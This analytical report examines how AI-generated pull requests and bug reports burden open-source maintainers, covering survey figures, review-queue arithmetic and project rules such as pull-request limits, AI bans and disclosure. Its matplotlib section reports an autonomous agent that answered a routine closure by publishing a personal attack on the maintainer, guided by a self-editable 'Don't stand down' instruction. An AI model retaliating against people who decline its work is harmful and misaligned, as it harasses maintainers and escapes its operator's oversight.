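Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the 25% comes from the impressions of 111 respondents. The Linux Foundation recruited them through its own newsletters and social media and those of partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the survey. There is also no matching estimate from before coding agents, so the figure can't show how much has changed.

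Afroz and colleagues call the situation an ecosystem-wide structural crisis, based partly on blog posts, Reddit threads and a mailing list for open-source mentors. These sources show what overwhelmed maintainers complain about, but maintainers without a problem have less reason to post. The situation looks milder in the 2025 pull request data, where the average project had slightly more to review and strangers had a much lower chance of success.

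### Where the extra work lands

The load is uneven, so some projects can be in serious trouble even when the average rise is small. Kibana, a data-visualisation tool from the company Elastic, received an average of 303 pull requests a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025. The 2025 increase of 181 a week equals about a third of the extra 520 across all 294 repositories. Many of Kibana's pull requests probably come from Elastic's own staff, so the increase didn't necessarily come from outside contributors.

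Complaints are also concentrated in a small share of repositories. Pull requests flagged as slop have grown steeply, but Raskin and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of the repositories they searched.

Large projects seem to struggle more, although they have more people to share the work. In the Linux Foundation survey, 69% of maintainers on projects with more than 50 contributors reported more contributions, and 64% said reviews now took longer. They estimated that 31% of pull requests were slop. Their most common concern was burnout, at 63%, followed by the quality of contributions, at 60%. Carter writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that people working alone or in small teams often see immediate gains from AI.

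A burst of hundreds of bug reports would disrupt a volunteer project even if the rest of the year were quiet. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and each may take two to eight hours to handle. At two hours each, 100 reports would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. These figures are one person's estimates, and they cover bug reports rather than pull requests.

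### A queue with five review hours a week

If a project's maintainers have five hours a week for reviews and each full review takes half an hour, they can do ten a week. When more submissions than that arrive, they don't have time to review them all in full.

Before agents, the maintainers receive eight pull requests each week, four of them worth merging. They review all eight in four hours and find the four good ones.

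Now suppose 24 changes arrive each week, five of them good. The project receives more good changes than before, but the maintainers can still do only ten reviews. If they choose at random, they find 10 × 5/24, or about two good changes. They merge half as many as before while working an hour longer.

A quick triage helps if it works well. Suppose the maintainers spend three minutes on each of the 24 changes, or 1.2 hours in total, and pass 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. On average, four good and 3.8 bad changes pass. The remaining 3.8 hours are enough for 7.6 full reviews, so the maintainers review almost all of these and find about 3.9 good changes. They also wrongly reject one good change a week during triage.

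| | Arrivals | Good changes | Full reviews | Good changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| More arrivals, random choice | 24 | 5 | 10 | 2.1 |
| More arrivals, accurate triage | 24 | 5 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| More arrivals, poor triage | 24 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the first look still passes 80% of the good changes but also 60% of the bad ones, perhaps because agents have made them look tidy. The maintainers then find slightly fewer good changes than if they had skipped triage and chosen at random. With these numbers, triage is worth doing only if it stops at least 44% of the bad changes. A maintainer who sorts submissions by how well the description is written may therefore be wasting the three minutes.

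### What each practice took for granted

The older practices worked partly because human senders had traits that maintainers rarely had to think about. Writing a patch took time. Senders usually remembered what a maintainer had told them and stopped after a clear refusal. Patches from different people were also mostly independent, so one person's mistake didn't turn up in ten other submissions the same day.

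| Practice | Assumption that fails | Where the practice still works |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing everything | A change costs the sender time | Projects with enough review hours for all their pull requests |
| Explaining every refusal | The sender remembers the reason and stops | Exchanges with a person who reads the answer |
| Mentoring newcomers | The sender remembers what they learn | Newcomers who have shown that they want to learn |
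| First come, first served | Submissions are independent | Short queues in which nobody sends a large batch |
| Trusting effort as a filter | A change costs the sender time | Work that the sender can't easily leave to an agent |

Maintainers could promise to review every patch because people could write only so many, so nobody had to enforce a limit. In material collected by Afroz and colleagues, a mentor wrote that it was "just not realistic" for any maintainer to look at everything now coming in. But the average repository in their data went from about 26 pull requests a week to only 28. A project that could review all 26 can probably review 28, and it would lose good changes if it stopped reviewing everything because other projects can't keep up.

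**Explaining every refusal**, even briefly, takes a minute or two per change. In the queue above, two minutes for each of the 19 bad changes comes to 38 minutes a week, a little more than one full review. That is manageable if each explanation ends the exchange. But an agent can use the explanation to write a revised patch within minutes, which gives the maintainer something else to read. If the agent's session has ended and its user never checks the page, nobody on the sender's side sees the explanation. One blog post in the same collection includes the complaint that rejecting such pull requests "takes more time than just writing the code."

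Saying nothing would save time, but the maintainer often can't tell whether a person is waiting for the reason.

### A refusal that didn't end the exchange

The matplotlib incident of February 2026 is an extreme case of a sender that didn't stop. Scott Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself. In his second post, he says he spent more time describing the solution and measuring its effect than writing the code would have taken.

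Shambaugh had meant the task for a newcomer, but the agent MJ Rathbun took it. He closed the pull request under the human-in-the-loop rule, and because teaching "is wasted on ephemeral AI agents". In his first post, which jmason.ie (2026) quotes, he called the closure routine. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

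The agent answered by publishing its 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described the set-up, which Shambaugh reproduces in his fourth post. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests. The agent also ran timed reminders to look for new projects and respond to comments. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

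The pull request, the attack and a later apology happened during a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Its account became inactive only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

A file that set the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down" for when it was right. The operator didn't know when that line had appeared, and the agent could edit the file. According to the same file, the agent kept no memory between sessions except its files. A maintainer's explanation could therefore affect its later behaviour only if the agent or its operator wrote it down.

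Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The operator is anonymous, so nobody can check their story. The distinction makes little difference for reviewing, because in every case a routine refusal led to more work for the maintainer.

The rule let Shambaugh close the pull request without a technical objection, which the maintainers reached only after further discussion. A reader commenting on his second post argued that he could have avoided the trouble by rejecting the change for technical reasons instead of because of who sent it. That might have gone better, but a technical objection can also invite a new version with new measurements, and the agent had instructions to keep responding.

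Shambaugh considered the attack the first of its kind, so maintainers have little reason to expect most refusals to end this way. A more common problem is a sender who prolongs the conversation by replying with an agent's answers.

### Mentoring a sender who may not remember

In the earlier break-even example, a careful reply was worth 12 minutes because it had a one in 50 chance of keeping a newcomer. If agents send so many of the first patches that this chance falls to one in 500, the same reply is worth about a minute.

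Mentoring also depends on seeing what someone has misunderstood. One mentor told a mailing list that patches used to show where contributors were confused and which design decisions they had struggled with, but that a language model hides this. Maintainers are then less likely to notice if a newcomer is confused. Another mentor felt that reviewers were now "doing free work for robots".

Mentoring may still work for people. In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that more maintainers thought newcomers needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less. AI may be bringing in people who can submit code before they know how the project works, and some of them could become good maintainers.

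Maintainers have difficulty identifying the newcomers who would benefit from a detailed explanation. They can start with a brief answer and save the longer one for someone who asks about it or comes back with an improvement they can discuss. This loses some shy or busy newcomers, but it avoids spending an hour on a sender that may be a scheduled task.

### Taking changes in order

Reviewing pull requests from oldest to newest seems fair when each person sends about one, but it works badly when one sender can submit enough in an afternoon to take a week to review.

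In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the query engine DataFusion and two related data projects, describes contributors sending more than ten pull requests in a single day. In a hypothetical queue with ten reviews a week, ten pull requests from one person would use up the week's reviews, and everyone who arrived an hour later would have to wait.

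The backlog grows by 14 pull requests a week, so a pull request opened after ten weeks will wait 14 weeks for a first look.

Regular contributors who need reviews to continue their work suffer most from this. Lamb says it often takes him weeks to get back to them, and that larger projects, such as changing how DataFusion orders joins, are moving more slowly than he would like. He partly blames his own habit of starting too many things at once.

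Batches have one advantage for maintainers, because patches from the same prompt probably share the same faults. If a maintainer finds that two out of ten misunderstand the code in the same way, they have good reason to close the other eight without a full review. Two bad patches would be weak evidence about the rest if the ten came from independent people.

Submissions from different accounts may not be independent, because several people can point similar agents at the same code and get the same results. Afroz and colleagues mention that the Linux kernel project moved duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports out of its private security list. Maintainers used to have good reason to treat several reports of a problem as a sign that many users had it. Now the reports may mean only that several people asked an agent to look for bugs, unless the senders can describe what happened when they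 used the software.

The same happens with beginner issues. A mentor described contributors "gobbling up" the simplest ones. In another case, someone opened an AI-generated issue and then an AI-generated pull request to fix it. The two looked like separate evidence that the project needed the change, but both came from the same source.

### Effort as a filter

According to GitHub, contributing by mailing list used to require people to learn a project's culture, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. This effort didn't guarantee quality, but most people who made it had engaged with the project, so maintainers could treat it as a sign of engagement without setting any test.

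Agents let contributors submit large, well-documented patches with much less effort. Lamb describes pull requests with long descriptions and substantial code and tests, but little about the problem they solve. A maintainer who still treats size and documentation as signs of commitment will spend the most time on the changes that are slowest to check.

Developers who avoided burnout told Heath that they matched their effort to the contributor's. This rule is also difficult to follow now, because the reviewer can't see whether the contributor spent a day checking the agent's work or a minute asking for it. A reviewer who assumes it was a minute treats careful users of AI the same as careless ones.

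The old difficulty of contributing was an unfair filter. GitHub notes that it excluded people, and many projects worked hard to make contributing easier. Someone who used a program every day but couldn't code had no practical way to fix a bug in it. Agents now let some of those people send patches, so restoring the old difficulty would block useful contributions along with the slop.

### Two maintainers with different experiences

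Lamb used to give newcomers priority because his projects needed people to write code and because helping them was an investment in the community. Those projects now have more code than reviewers can handle. Replies to his comments often come within minutes and look like unedited AI answers. He learns little from them, and he could put the same questions to an agent himself.

He therefore plans to look first at pull requests from people who use the software, then at those from past contributors, those that other contributors have approved, and those from established GitHub accounts. He admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers, but expects motivated ones to find a way.

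*What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (De Icaza, 2026) gives a much more positive account. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal windows into apps, and estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives.

He wasn't impressed at first. In other people's forks, he found fixes that hid the symptoms of bugs without dealing with the cause. In one fork, somebody had apparently set an agent to work on all of his open issues, and none of the results were worth merging. Over the past year, the patches have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. Many users now send him a detailed pull request instead of a bug report that he might never get to.

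The difference is probably due partly to who sends the changes. De Icaza assumes that every pull request comes from a user who ran into a real problem, and for a specialised library like SwiftTerm that may usually be true. It wasn't true of MJ Rathbun, whose operator had told it to look for bugs. Lamb puts actual users at the top of his list because they know what the change is for and want it to work, which is also why de Icaza welcomes his contributors.

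De Icaza also runs automatic reviews with both Claude and ChatGPT, which he pays for, before reading a contribution line by line. He says they regularly find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace by hand. He then passes the findings to the sender, or finishes the work himself if the sender has disappeared and the bug is serious.

De Icaza and Lamb agree about one kind of sender, whom de Icaza calls a "Promptsplainer", someone who pastes a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and posts its reply. De Icaza says that even an occasional encounter can be infuriating, but he thinks there is still a person to coach, while Lamb would rather spend that time elsewhere.

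Two individual accounts can't show which experience is more common. De Icaza's 80% is a share of his pull requests, so it doesn't show how many he receives. His approach may work because SwiftTerm gets a manageable number, and he acknowledges that reviewing this way is a structural challenge when a few maintainers already have too much to do.

### Do better patches solve the attention problem?

Better patches make each review more productive, but they don't give maintainers more time to review. Suppose 18 of the 24 weekly pull requests in the made-up queue are now good. Maintainers who review ten at random will find an average of 7.5 good ones, up from two. The other 10.5 good changes still go unreviewed each week.

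The three-minute triage also stops helping, because it takes time and there are few bad changes left to remove. If it still passes 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, the maintainers find only about seven good changes. They need to use the first look to decide which good changes matter most to the project instead. An agent that doesn't know the project's plans can't do much to help with that.

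People in the Linux Foundation survey who used AI estimated that it cut their review time by more than 40%, according to Zorz. A 40% cut would shorten a half-hour review to 18 minutes and allow almost 17 reviews a week instead of ten, which is still fewer than 24. The same people said AI roughly halved the time they spent writing code, so the number of submissions may keep growing. However, 64% of large projects' maintainers said reviews were taking longer. Both findings could be true if AI saves time on each step while the changes get harder to judge.

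The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggests that reports can improve in quality without falling in number. In 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said AI slop in security reports was overwhelming the project. By April 2026, Zorz reports, he said the slop had stopped and that curl was getting "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", almost all of them made with AI. Unlike nonsensical reports, which maintainers can dismiss, good ones require fixes.

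Good pull requests also create maintenance work after they are merged. In the earlier break-even example, each merged change needed two hours of later upkeep, so merging four changes a week adds eight hours of future work, and merging 7.5 adds 15.

However, not every good patch needs to reach the original project. De Icaza's team keeps some 60 to 80 improvements to the game engine Godot in its own copy of the code, and he says AI has made maintaining such a copy trivial. This weakens an older argument for merging a stranger's fix, that it saves the sender from reapplying the fix to every new release. If reapplying it now takes little work, a maintainer can more comfortably decline a change that only the sender needs. The project still gains from merging a fix for a bug that affects many users, because the other users may never find the copy that contains it.

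## What rules have projects set for incoming changes, and do they work?

Even a maintainer who is comfortable declining changes has to look at each one first, so many projects have set rules to reduce the number of changes that reach maintainers or to make bad ones quicker to dismiss. Some rules certainly stop submissions, because GitHub enforces them automatically. There is much less evidence about whether they stop more bad changes than good ones.

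| What the rule acts on | Example | How a sender can get past it without improving the change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | Kilo Code asks for at most three open pull requests at a time | Combine several changes in one pull request, or use a second account |
| Sender | PocketBase takes pull requests only from existing collaborators | Earn access with harmless work, then send careless work |
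| Form | Docusaurus requires approval in an issue before a significant change | Get the idea approved, then send code nobody has checked |
| Tool | Zig bans all AI-generated code and text | Remove the traces and say nothing |
| Reward | curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports | Carry on for the recognition |

### Limits on the number of changes

In 2026, GitHub introduced a setting that limits how many pull requests each person without write access can have open in a repository. Someone who reaches the limit can't open another until one of theirs is closed or merged. Pull requests that an AI agent opens for a user count towards that user's limit, but drafts don't. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access. An organisation can also apply one limit to all its repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*).

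Other projects only ask contributors to limit their open pull requests. Hora and colleagues quote the guidelines of Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, which set a limit of three, "especially if you are a new contributor".

A per-person limit on pull requests works well when one person sends a large batch. If a project can review ten pull requests a week and someone sends ten in an afternoon, a limit of two leaves eight of that week's reviews for other people. The sender, instead of the maintainer, also has to decide which two matter most.

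Limiting how many pull requests each account can open works less well when they come from many accounts. The 1,786 slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 accounts. Even if projects had allowed each account only one pull request ever, 1,074 would still have arrived. A limit on how many an account can have open at once would probably have stopped far fewer than the other 712, since maintainers typically closed slop pull requests within hours and the sender could then open another.

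The limit also doesn't stop someone from sending one change to each of several hundred unconnected projects. GitHub says it is exploring controls for this.

In GitHub's announcement, maintainers praise the limit. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, says it has made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says it keeps outside contributions manageable. But GitHub chose these comments to promote its own feature, and the announcement has no figures on how submissions or merges changed.

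### Rules about the sender

GitHub also lets maintainers restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off entirely. PocketBase, a small database server, restricted them to collaborators and described this as a temporary response to "recent LLM spam". Outsiders can still open an issue or discussion that links to a fix in their fork, and the maintainers decide when to look at it. In January 2026, the founder of the drawing tool tldraw announced that he would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders, according to the analyst firm RedMonk.

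Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch system is less drastic. It requires trusted maintainers to approve people before they can take part in a project. Hashimoto, who uses AI heavily in his own work, also created Ghostty, a terminal program. CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* describes how Ghostty's rules became stricter. In August 2025, the project began requiring people to disclose AI use so that maintainers could judge how carefully to review. A full AI policy replaced that rule in January 2026.

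Ghostty also has a public "denouncement list" of people who have sent slop. Nobody on the list can contribute again, and other projects may use it too.

Vouching makes sense because someone's past behaviour helps predict their next change. But the approval still stands if that person starts using an agent and stops reading what it writes. With a shared list of offenders, one maintainer's wrong guess about AI use could count against a newcomer at other projects whose maintainers never saw the code.

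### Rules about the form

Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, requires people to get approval in an issue before sending a significant change. Its maintainers had been receiving obviously AI-generated, 1,000-line pull requests for features nobody had requested. This kind of rule lets maintainers decide whether they want a change before they have any code to read. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues that contributors now have to explain what they intend, and "we can just straight up say, hey, no".

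But approving an idea doesn't improve the code that follows. Agents can also write proposals as easily as patches, so the extra work may move from pull requests to issues. GitHub is developing a similar limit for issues.

**Proof of testing** is useful only if a maintainer can check it. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues received AI-generated "screenshots" of a user interface that didn't exist. A test that the maintainer can run on the old code is much harder to fake.

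**Disclosure** is a more common requirement. Hora and colleagues found it in 48.8% of their 281 policies. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to mark AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag and requires a person to sign off on the change so someone is legally accountable.

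Disclosing AI use can help a reviewer decide what to check, but it doesn't change the code. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) similarly distinguishes making AI use visible from giving reviewers the evidence they need.

Projects also disagree about how contributors should disclose AI use. RustPython asks for an "Assisted-by" tag and forbids the "Co-authored-by" tag that many agents add. Apache Kafka accepts either, while Requests, a Python library, tells contributors to remove any tag naming an AI as co-author. Someone who contributes to all three could easily break a rule by accident.

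Some people conceal their AI use. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) describes crediting AI as strategic communication rather than simple transparency. If honest people are more likely to disclose AI use, a maintainer who treats disclosure as a bad sign will penalise the more honest contributors.

It is harder to check whether contributors understand their changes. Ghostty tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI tools. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) suggests testing this during review by having contributors answer questions without AI, but in a written discussion the maintainer can't tell whether they used it.

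Vitest, a testing tool, has a simpler check. Its maintainers add the label "maybe automated" to pull requests that seem to have no person behind them, and the project closes these after three days unless a real person responds. This clears out pull requests from abandoned agent sessions with almost no work for maintainers. It wouldn't reliably stop an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator had told it to answer comments itself.

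### Bans on AI-written code

The programming language Zig accepts no code or text from language models. The video downloader yt-dlp bans AI tools for every kind of contribution. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* covers nearly 90 organisations and finds that complete bans tend to be concentrated in lower-level system projects, where reviewers have the least time.

A ban lets maintainers close a pull request without discussing its merits, but it excludes good AI-written changes along with the bad ones. It also depends heavily on contributors' honesty. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* collects arguments about the policy of GCC, a widely used compiler. One commenter argued that unenforceable rules that punish honesty make people dishonest. Another replied that people who lie about their code eventually slip up, because they must answer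 questions about it for years. That may deter regular contributors, but someone who sends one patch and disappears doesn't face years of questions.

A third commenter, who maintains manual pages and has enforced a ban, said AI was easy to spot in larger changes from newcomers because the code tends to have basic mistakes within a line or two of the same thing done perfectly. But this maintainer can't count the AI-written changes that went unnoticed, and better models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

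Some projects ban only agents that work without supervision. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, use their contribution guidelines to tell such agents to stop and to remove llama.cpp from their list of targets. This may work on an agent that reads and follows a project's instructions, unless its operator has told it to ignore them.

### Ending the reward

curl's best-known rule change concerns vulnerability reports, not pull requests. The project had paid people who found security flaws, but it ended the programme in January 2026, after six years and $86,000 in payments. According to an account cited by Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports had reduced the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Maintainers therefore had to examine 20 to 30 reports to find a real flaw, instead of six, and a single report could take hours to check.

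Payment attracts careless reports when they take almost no effort to produce. For example, if the reward were $600 and a careless report had a one in 30 chance of earning it, sending one would be worth $20 on average, which may be enough for a few minutes of prompting. Without the reward, the sender would have only a chance of recognition.

By April, curl's Daniel Stenberg was saying that the slop had stopped but good AI-made reports kept increasing. Ending the reward could explain why careless reporters left, and contributions to Hacktoberfest also fell after it dropped its T-shirt reward. But better AI models are a more likely reason for the increase in good reports, and they may also have reduced the slop. We can't separate the two causes from one project's experience.

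Few projects can copy curl, because most never paid for pull requests. Their contributors may want something to show an employer, and GitHub has more control over that than any maintainer does. Afroz and colleagues argue that GitHub's contribution graphs and pull request counts encourage visible activity, which maintainers must then handle one pull request at a time. GitHub wants to give more recognition to other work, such as sorting issues. This might improve the work people do for credit, although agents can sort issues too.

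### How common are the rules?

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. About half (51%) required disclosure, and 74% required a person to oversee the work.

Of the 281 policies in the later study, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI for code. This doesn't show that projects have become more permissive, because the later study covered twice as many repositories and added 36 well-known projects and organisations. It also counted policies that forbid AI, whereas the earlier one counted those that discourage it. In both samples of popular repositories, the researchers found a policy in only about one in eight.

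Most of the rules are new. Hora and colleagues also followed 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy. Projects created 84 of them in 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of the 92.

The 281 policies mention measures against slop 188 times. Closing pull requests after little or no review accounts for 91 of these mentions and banning users for 39. These two measures make up 69% of the total, and both respond to changes that have already been submitted. Only three policies limit the number of pull requests, and three stop accepting them. These counts miss projects that changed a GitHub setting without writing it down.

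In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 67 prominent projects and identified three general approaches and 12 strategies, which cover issues, reviews and security reports as well as code. They argue that whether to ban AI is only a small part of the decision.

*You can contribute if you* (2026) found that almost no contribution policies treat bug fixes differently from new features. The one clear argument for separating them is that a maintainer can check whether a bug is gone but has to judge a feature's design. So a project could ask that a bug fix come with a test that fails without it, and that a feature be approved in advance.

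### Which measures do practitioners prefer?

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and identified 11 strategies for dealing with AI-generated contributions. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one in their own projects.

| Strategy | Effort for the project | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter CI checks | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unread | Low | 71% |
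| Check that contributors understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions by size, account age and similar signs | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Review the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
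| Require verified identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Rotate triage duties and involve the community | High | 34% |

A majority supported every low- and medium-effort strategy but none of the high-effort ones. Sharing out triage ranked last, probably because it needs volunteers that many projects don't have.

The survey measured willingness to adopt the strategies, not how well they worked. Stricter CI was the most popular, but it is one of the easier ones for an agent to satisfy, because the agent can run the tests and revise its code until they pass. It still saves maintainers from reading code that doesn't work. Maintainers would probably learn more about a contributor by checking for understanding, but somebody has to ask the questions and judge the answers.

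The researchers recruited people through their own networks and by emailing maintainers and contributors from the 294 repositories they had studied. People worried about AI contributions may have been more likely to reply.

### What happened after projects adopted rules?

The main evidence comes from Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, who analysed 385 AI policies and their effects. Hora and colleagues summarise the benefits as more disclosure of AI use, more engagement from maintainers and richer discussion during review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that code quality also differed after projects adopted a policy.

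The rise in disclosure suggests that some contributors read and follow the rules. Richer discussion could mean that contributors are explaining their work better, or that maintainers are spending more time on each pull request. Projects that write a policy may already be paying more attention to AI, so the policy may not be the cause. None of these results shows that maintainers had less to review.

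One of the eleven strategies, using an AI reviewer, may bring in more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared maintainers who had adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer with others who hadn't yet, and found that pull requests started by people rose substantially in the first month after adoption. The extra changes may have been welcome, but a project that installs an AI reviewer to shorten its queue can't assume that the number of submissions will stay the same.

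Ghostty replaced its disclosure rule with a stricter policy after five months, which is weak evidence that disclosure alone wasn't enough. Manita and Amari propose three levels of AI policy for projects with different needs, but say the evidence needed to set the details doesn't exist yet. Hora and colleagues also leave open whether the measures they identified reduce slop without discouraging legitimate contributors.

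GitHub could help show whether the pull request limit works, because it has records of which projects turned it on and when. Researchers could compare those projects with similar ones that turned it on later. They would need to count good changes as well as submissions, and check a year later whether first-time contributors had come back.

### What do the rules cost newcomers?

Rules about who may submit changes mostly affect newcomers, because regular contributors already have access or know someone who can vouch for them. GitHub acknowledges that such restrictions can disproportionately affect well-meaning first-time contributors, so it made them optional.

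Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap", in which a project closes itself to outsiders to protect its maintainers. The project seems healthy for years because newcomers take a long time to become maintainers, but when the current maintainers leave, nobody is ready to replace them. For example, if a project gets 40 first-time contributors a year and 2% of them would eventually join its core group, it would lose about four future core developers every five years by turning them all away. This is still a prediction, because most of the rules are less than a year old and researchers couldn't have observed the loss yet.

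Bans on AI tools may also deter people who would have contributed with AI's help. In a survey for *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), 80% of respondents agreed that AI support makes them more comfortable making a first open-source contribution, though this doesn't show that their contributions are good. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% forbid AI in comments and discussions, which is hardest on people who don't write English well. Directus, a content management tool, instead lets contributors use AI to draft or translate what they write.

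Other rules are meant to protect newcomers. Six projects, including Firefox and the compiler project LLVM, reserve "good first issues" for them. Zig's maintainers see reviewing someone's first pull request as an investment in a possible future contributor, which is one reason they object to AI-written pull requests.

In heise's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop*, Peter Steinberger, who develops the AI agent OpenClaw, calls anyone's first pull request a "victory for our society", whatever its quality. Society may well benefit when more people learn to build software, but maintainers have to review their pull requests. OpenClaw receives so many pull requests that the project had to build its own bots to fight spam.

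### Can a project stay open without limits?

Projects that stay open to outside contributions don't necessarily give newcomers a fair chance. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) found that popular projects merged a declining share of newcomers' pull requests over four years. Even if the projects merged every one still open, the final year's share would reach only 52.8%. The study mentions AI-generated submissions as a possible cause but couldn't identify them.

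Low-effort submissions also "quietly tax every thoughtful contributor waiting in the queue", according to *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. One mentor wrote on the mailing list studied by Afroz and colleagues that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off from mentoring because of burnout. A newcomer to one of those groups finds nobody to mentor them, whatever the group's rules are.

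A rule that turns away some good changes can still lead maintainers to merge more of them, if they were already missing most of the good ones. In the earlier made-up queue, maintainers could review only ten of the 24 weekly changes and found about two of the five good ones. If a rule kept out 60% of the bad changes and 20% of the good ones, about 12 changes would arrive, four of them good, and the maintainers would find about 3.4 of those four.

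The same rule makes less sense for a quiet project. If eight changes arrive each week, four of them good, the maintainers can already review them all. The rule would save them about an hour and a half a week but lose roughly four good changes every five weeks. A project with a small queue therefore has little reason to copy a famous project's restrictions.

Rules that exclude the same number of changes can affect newcomers differently. A limit of two open pull requests hardly affects someone who wants to fix one bug. Requiring an issue first makes that person wait, and they may give up if nobody answers. Accepting changes only from collaborators shuts them out completely, unless the maintainers actually look at the forks people link to. An overloaded project can start with the limit, but if its slop comes from hundreds of people sending one change each, it will probably need a stricter rule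 as well.

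## What carries over to agents that propose changes in their owners' own code?

The changes discussed in this section are agent-initiated, because the team only told the agent what kind of problem to look for. A team that runs its own agent controls both the agent and the project, so it can enforce rules that an open-source maintainer can only ask strangers to follow. The team still has to decide whether it wants each change, check code that nobody specified, and find someone to maintain it.

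### Tools that look for work

GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* (2026) describes more than 100 automated workflows that GitHub, Microsoft Research and others built and ran, mostly in one repository. Each workflow is a set of written instructions that an agent follows on a schedule or after some event. Some only write reports, while others open pull requests. According to the post, no person can read all the output, but another workflow can.

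One of them, the Large File Simplifier, runs every weekday. It finds the largest source file. If that file has grown too long and no earlier issue is still waiting, it opens one issue that proposes how to split the file. Other agents then write the code. Some workflows spread a task over several days. A performance workflow in *Meet the Workflows*, GitHub's series of posts about the factory, looks for slow code, then sets up measurements, and only then tries to make the code faster.

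The table combines merge figures from GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* posts on refactoring (2026) and continuous improvement, and from the series' final post.

| Workflow | What it looks for | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Function Refactor | Functions in the wrong file | 142 | 112 (79%) |
| Large File Simplifier | Files that have grown too long | 33 | 26 (79%) |
| Go Module Usage Expert | Better ways to use outside libraries | 74 | 58 (78%) |
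| Typist | Loosely defined types of data | 25 | 19 (76%) |
| Repository Quality Improver | A different kind of problem each day | 40 | 25 (62%) |
| Discussion Task Miner | Tasks that come up in discussions | 105 | 60 (57%) |

The team merged 78% of the pull requests from the first four workflows, which each look for one kind of problem, and 59% of those from the two broader ones. This is some evidence for giving an agent a narrow job, though the broader workflows' tasks may have been harder.

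The rates leave out ideas that the team dropped before any agent wrote code. Typist produced 57 reports, which led to 22 issues and then 25 pull requests, so at least 35 of the reports led to no issue. In GitHub's example, a person read a report and asked another agent to turn it into a plan. The 76% measures how often the team kept code that an agent had already written, and the team probably wanted a much smaller share of Typist's ideas. The figures also come from the people who built the workflows, and they count a merged change as a success even if it caused trouble a month later.

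Elastic, the company behind Kibana, offers a more cautious refactoring agent. According to Elastic's *Refactor Opportunist*, the agent runs once a week, picks the most valuable structural improvement it can find, and tries it on one small part of the code. If the build and tests pass, it files an issue with the working example and a plan for the rest. Most runs end without a proposal.

Security agents can justify their changes more easily, because a crash or a working attack shows that the problem exists. Google has connected its bug-finding service OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an agent that looks for the cause of a flaw and writes a patch. CodeMender also sends patches to other people's projects. The Hacker News (2025) quotes its developers as saying that projects had accepted 72 of its fixes in six months, but we can't calculate an acceptance rate without the number refused. Google DeepMind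 (2025) said at the time that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to maintainers.

### How a team's position differs from a maintainer's

| | Team with its own agent | Maintainer facing strangers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | Sets the schedule and a limit | Can limit each account, but not the number of accounts |
| Kind of change | Chooses the task and the files in advance | Finds out when the change arrives |
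| Proposal before code | Builds it into the workflow | Can require it, but some senders ignore the rule |
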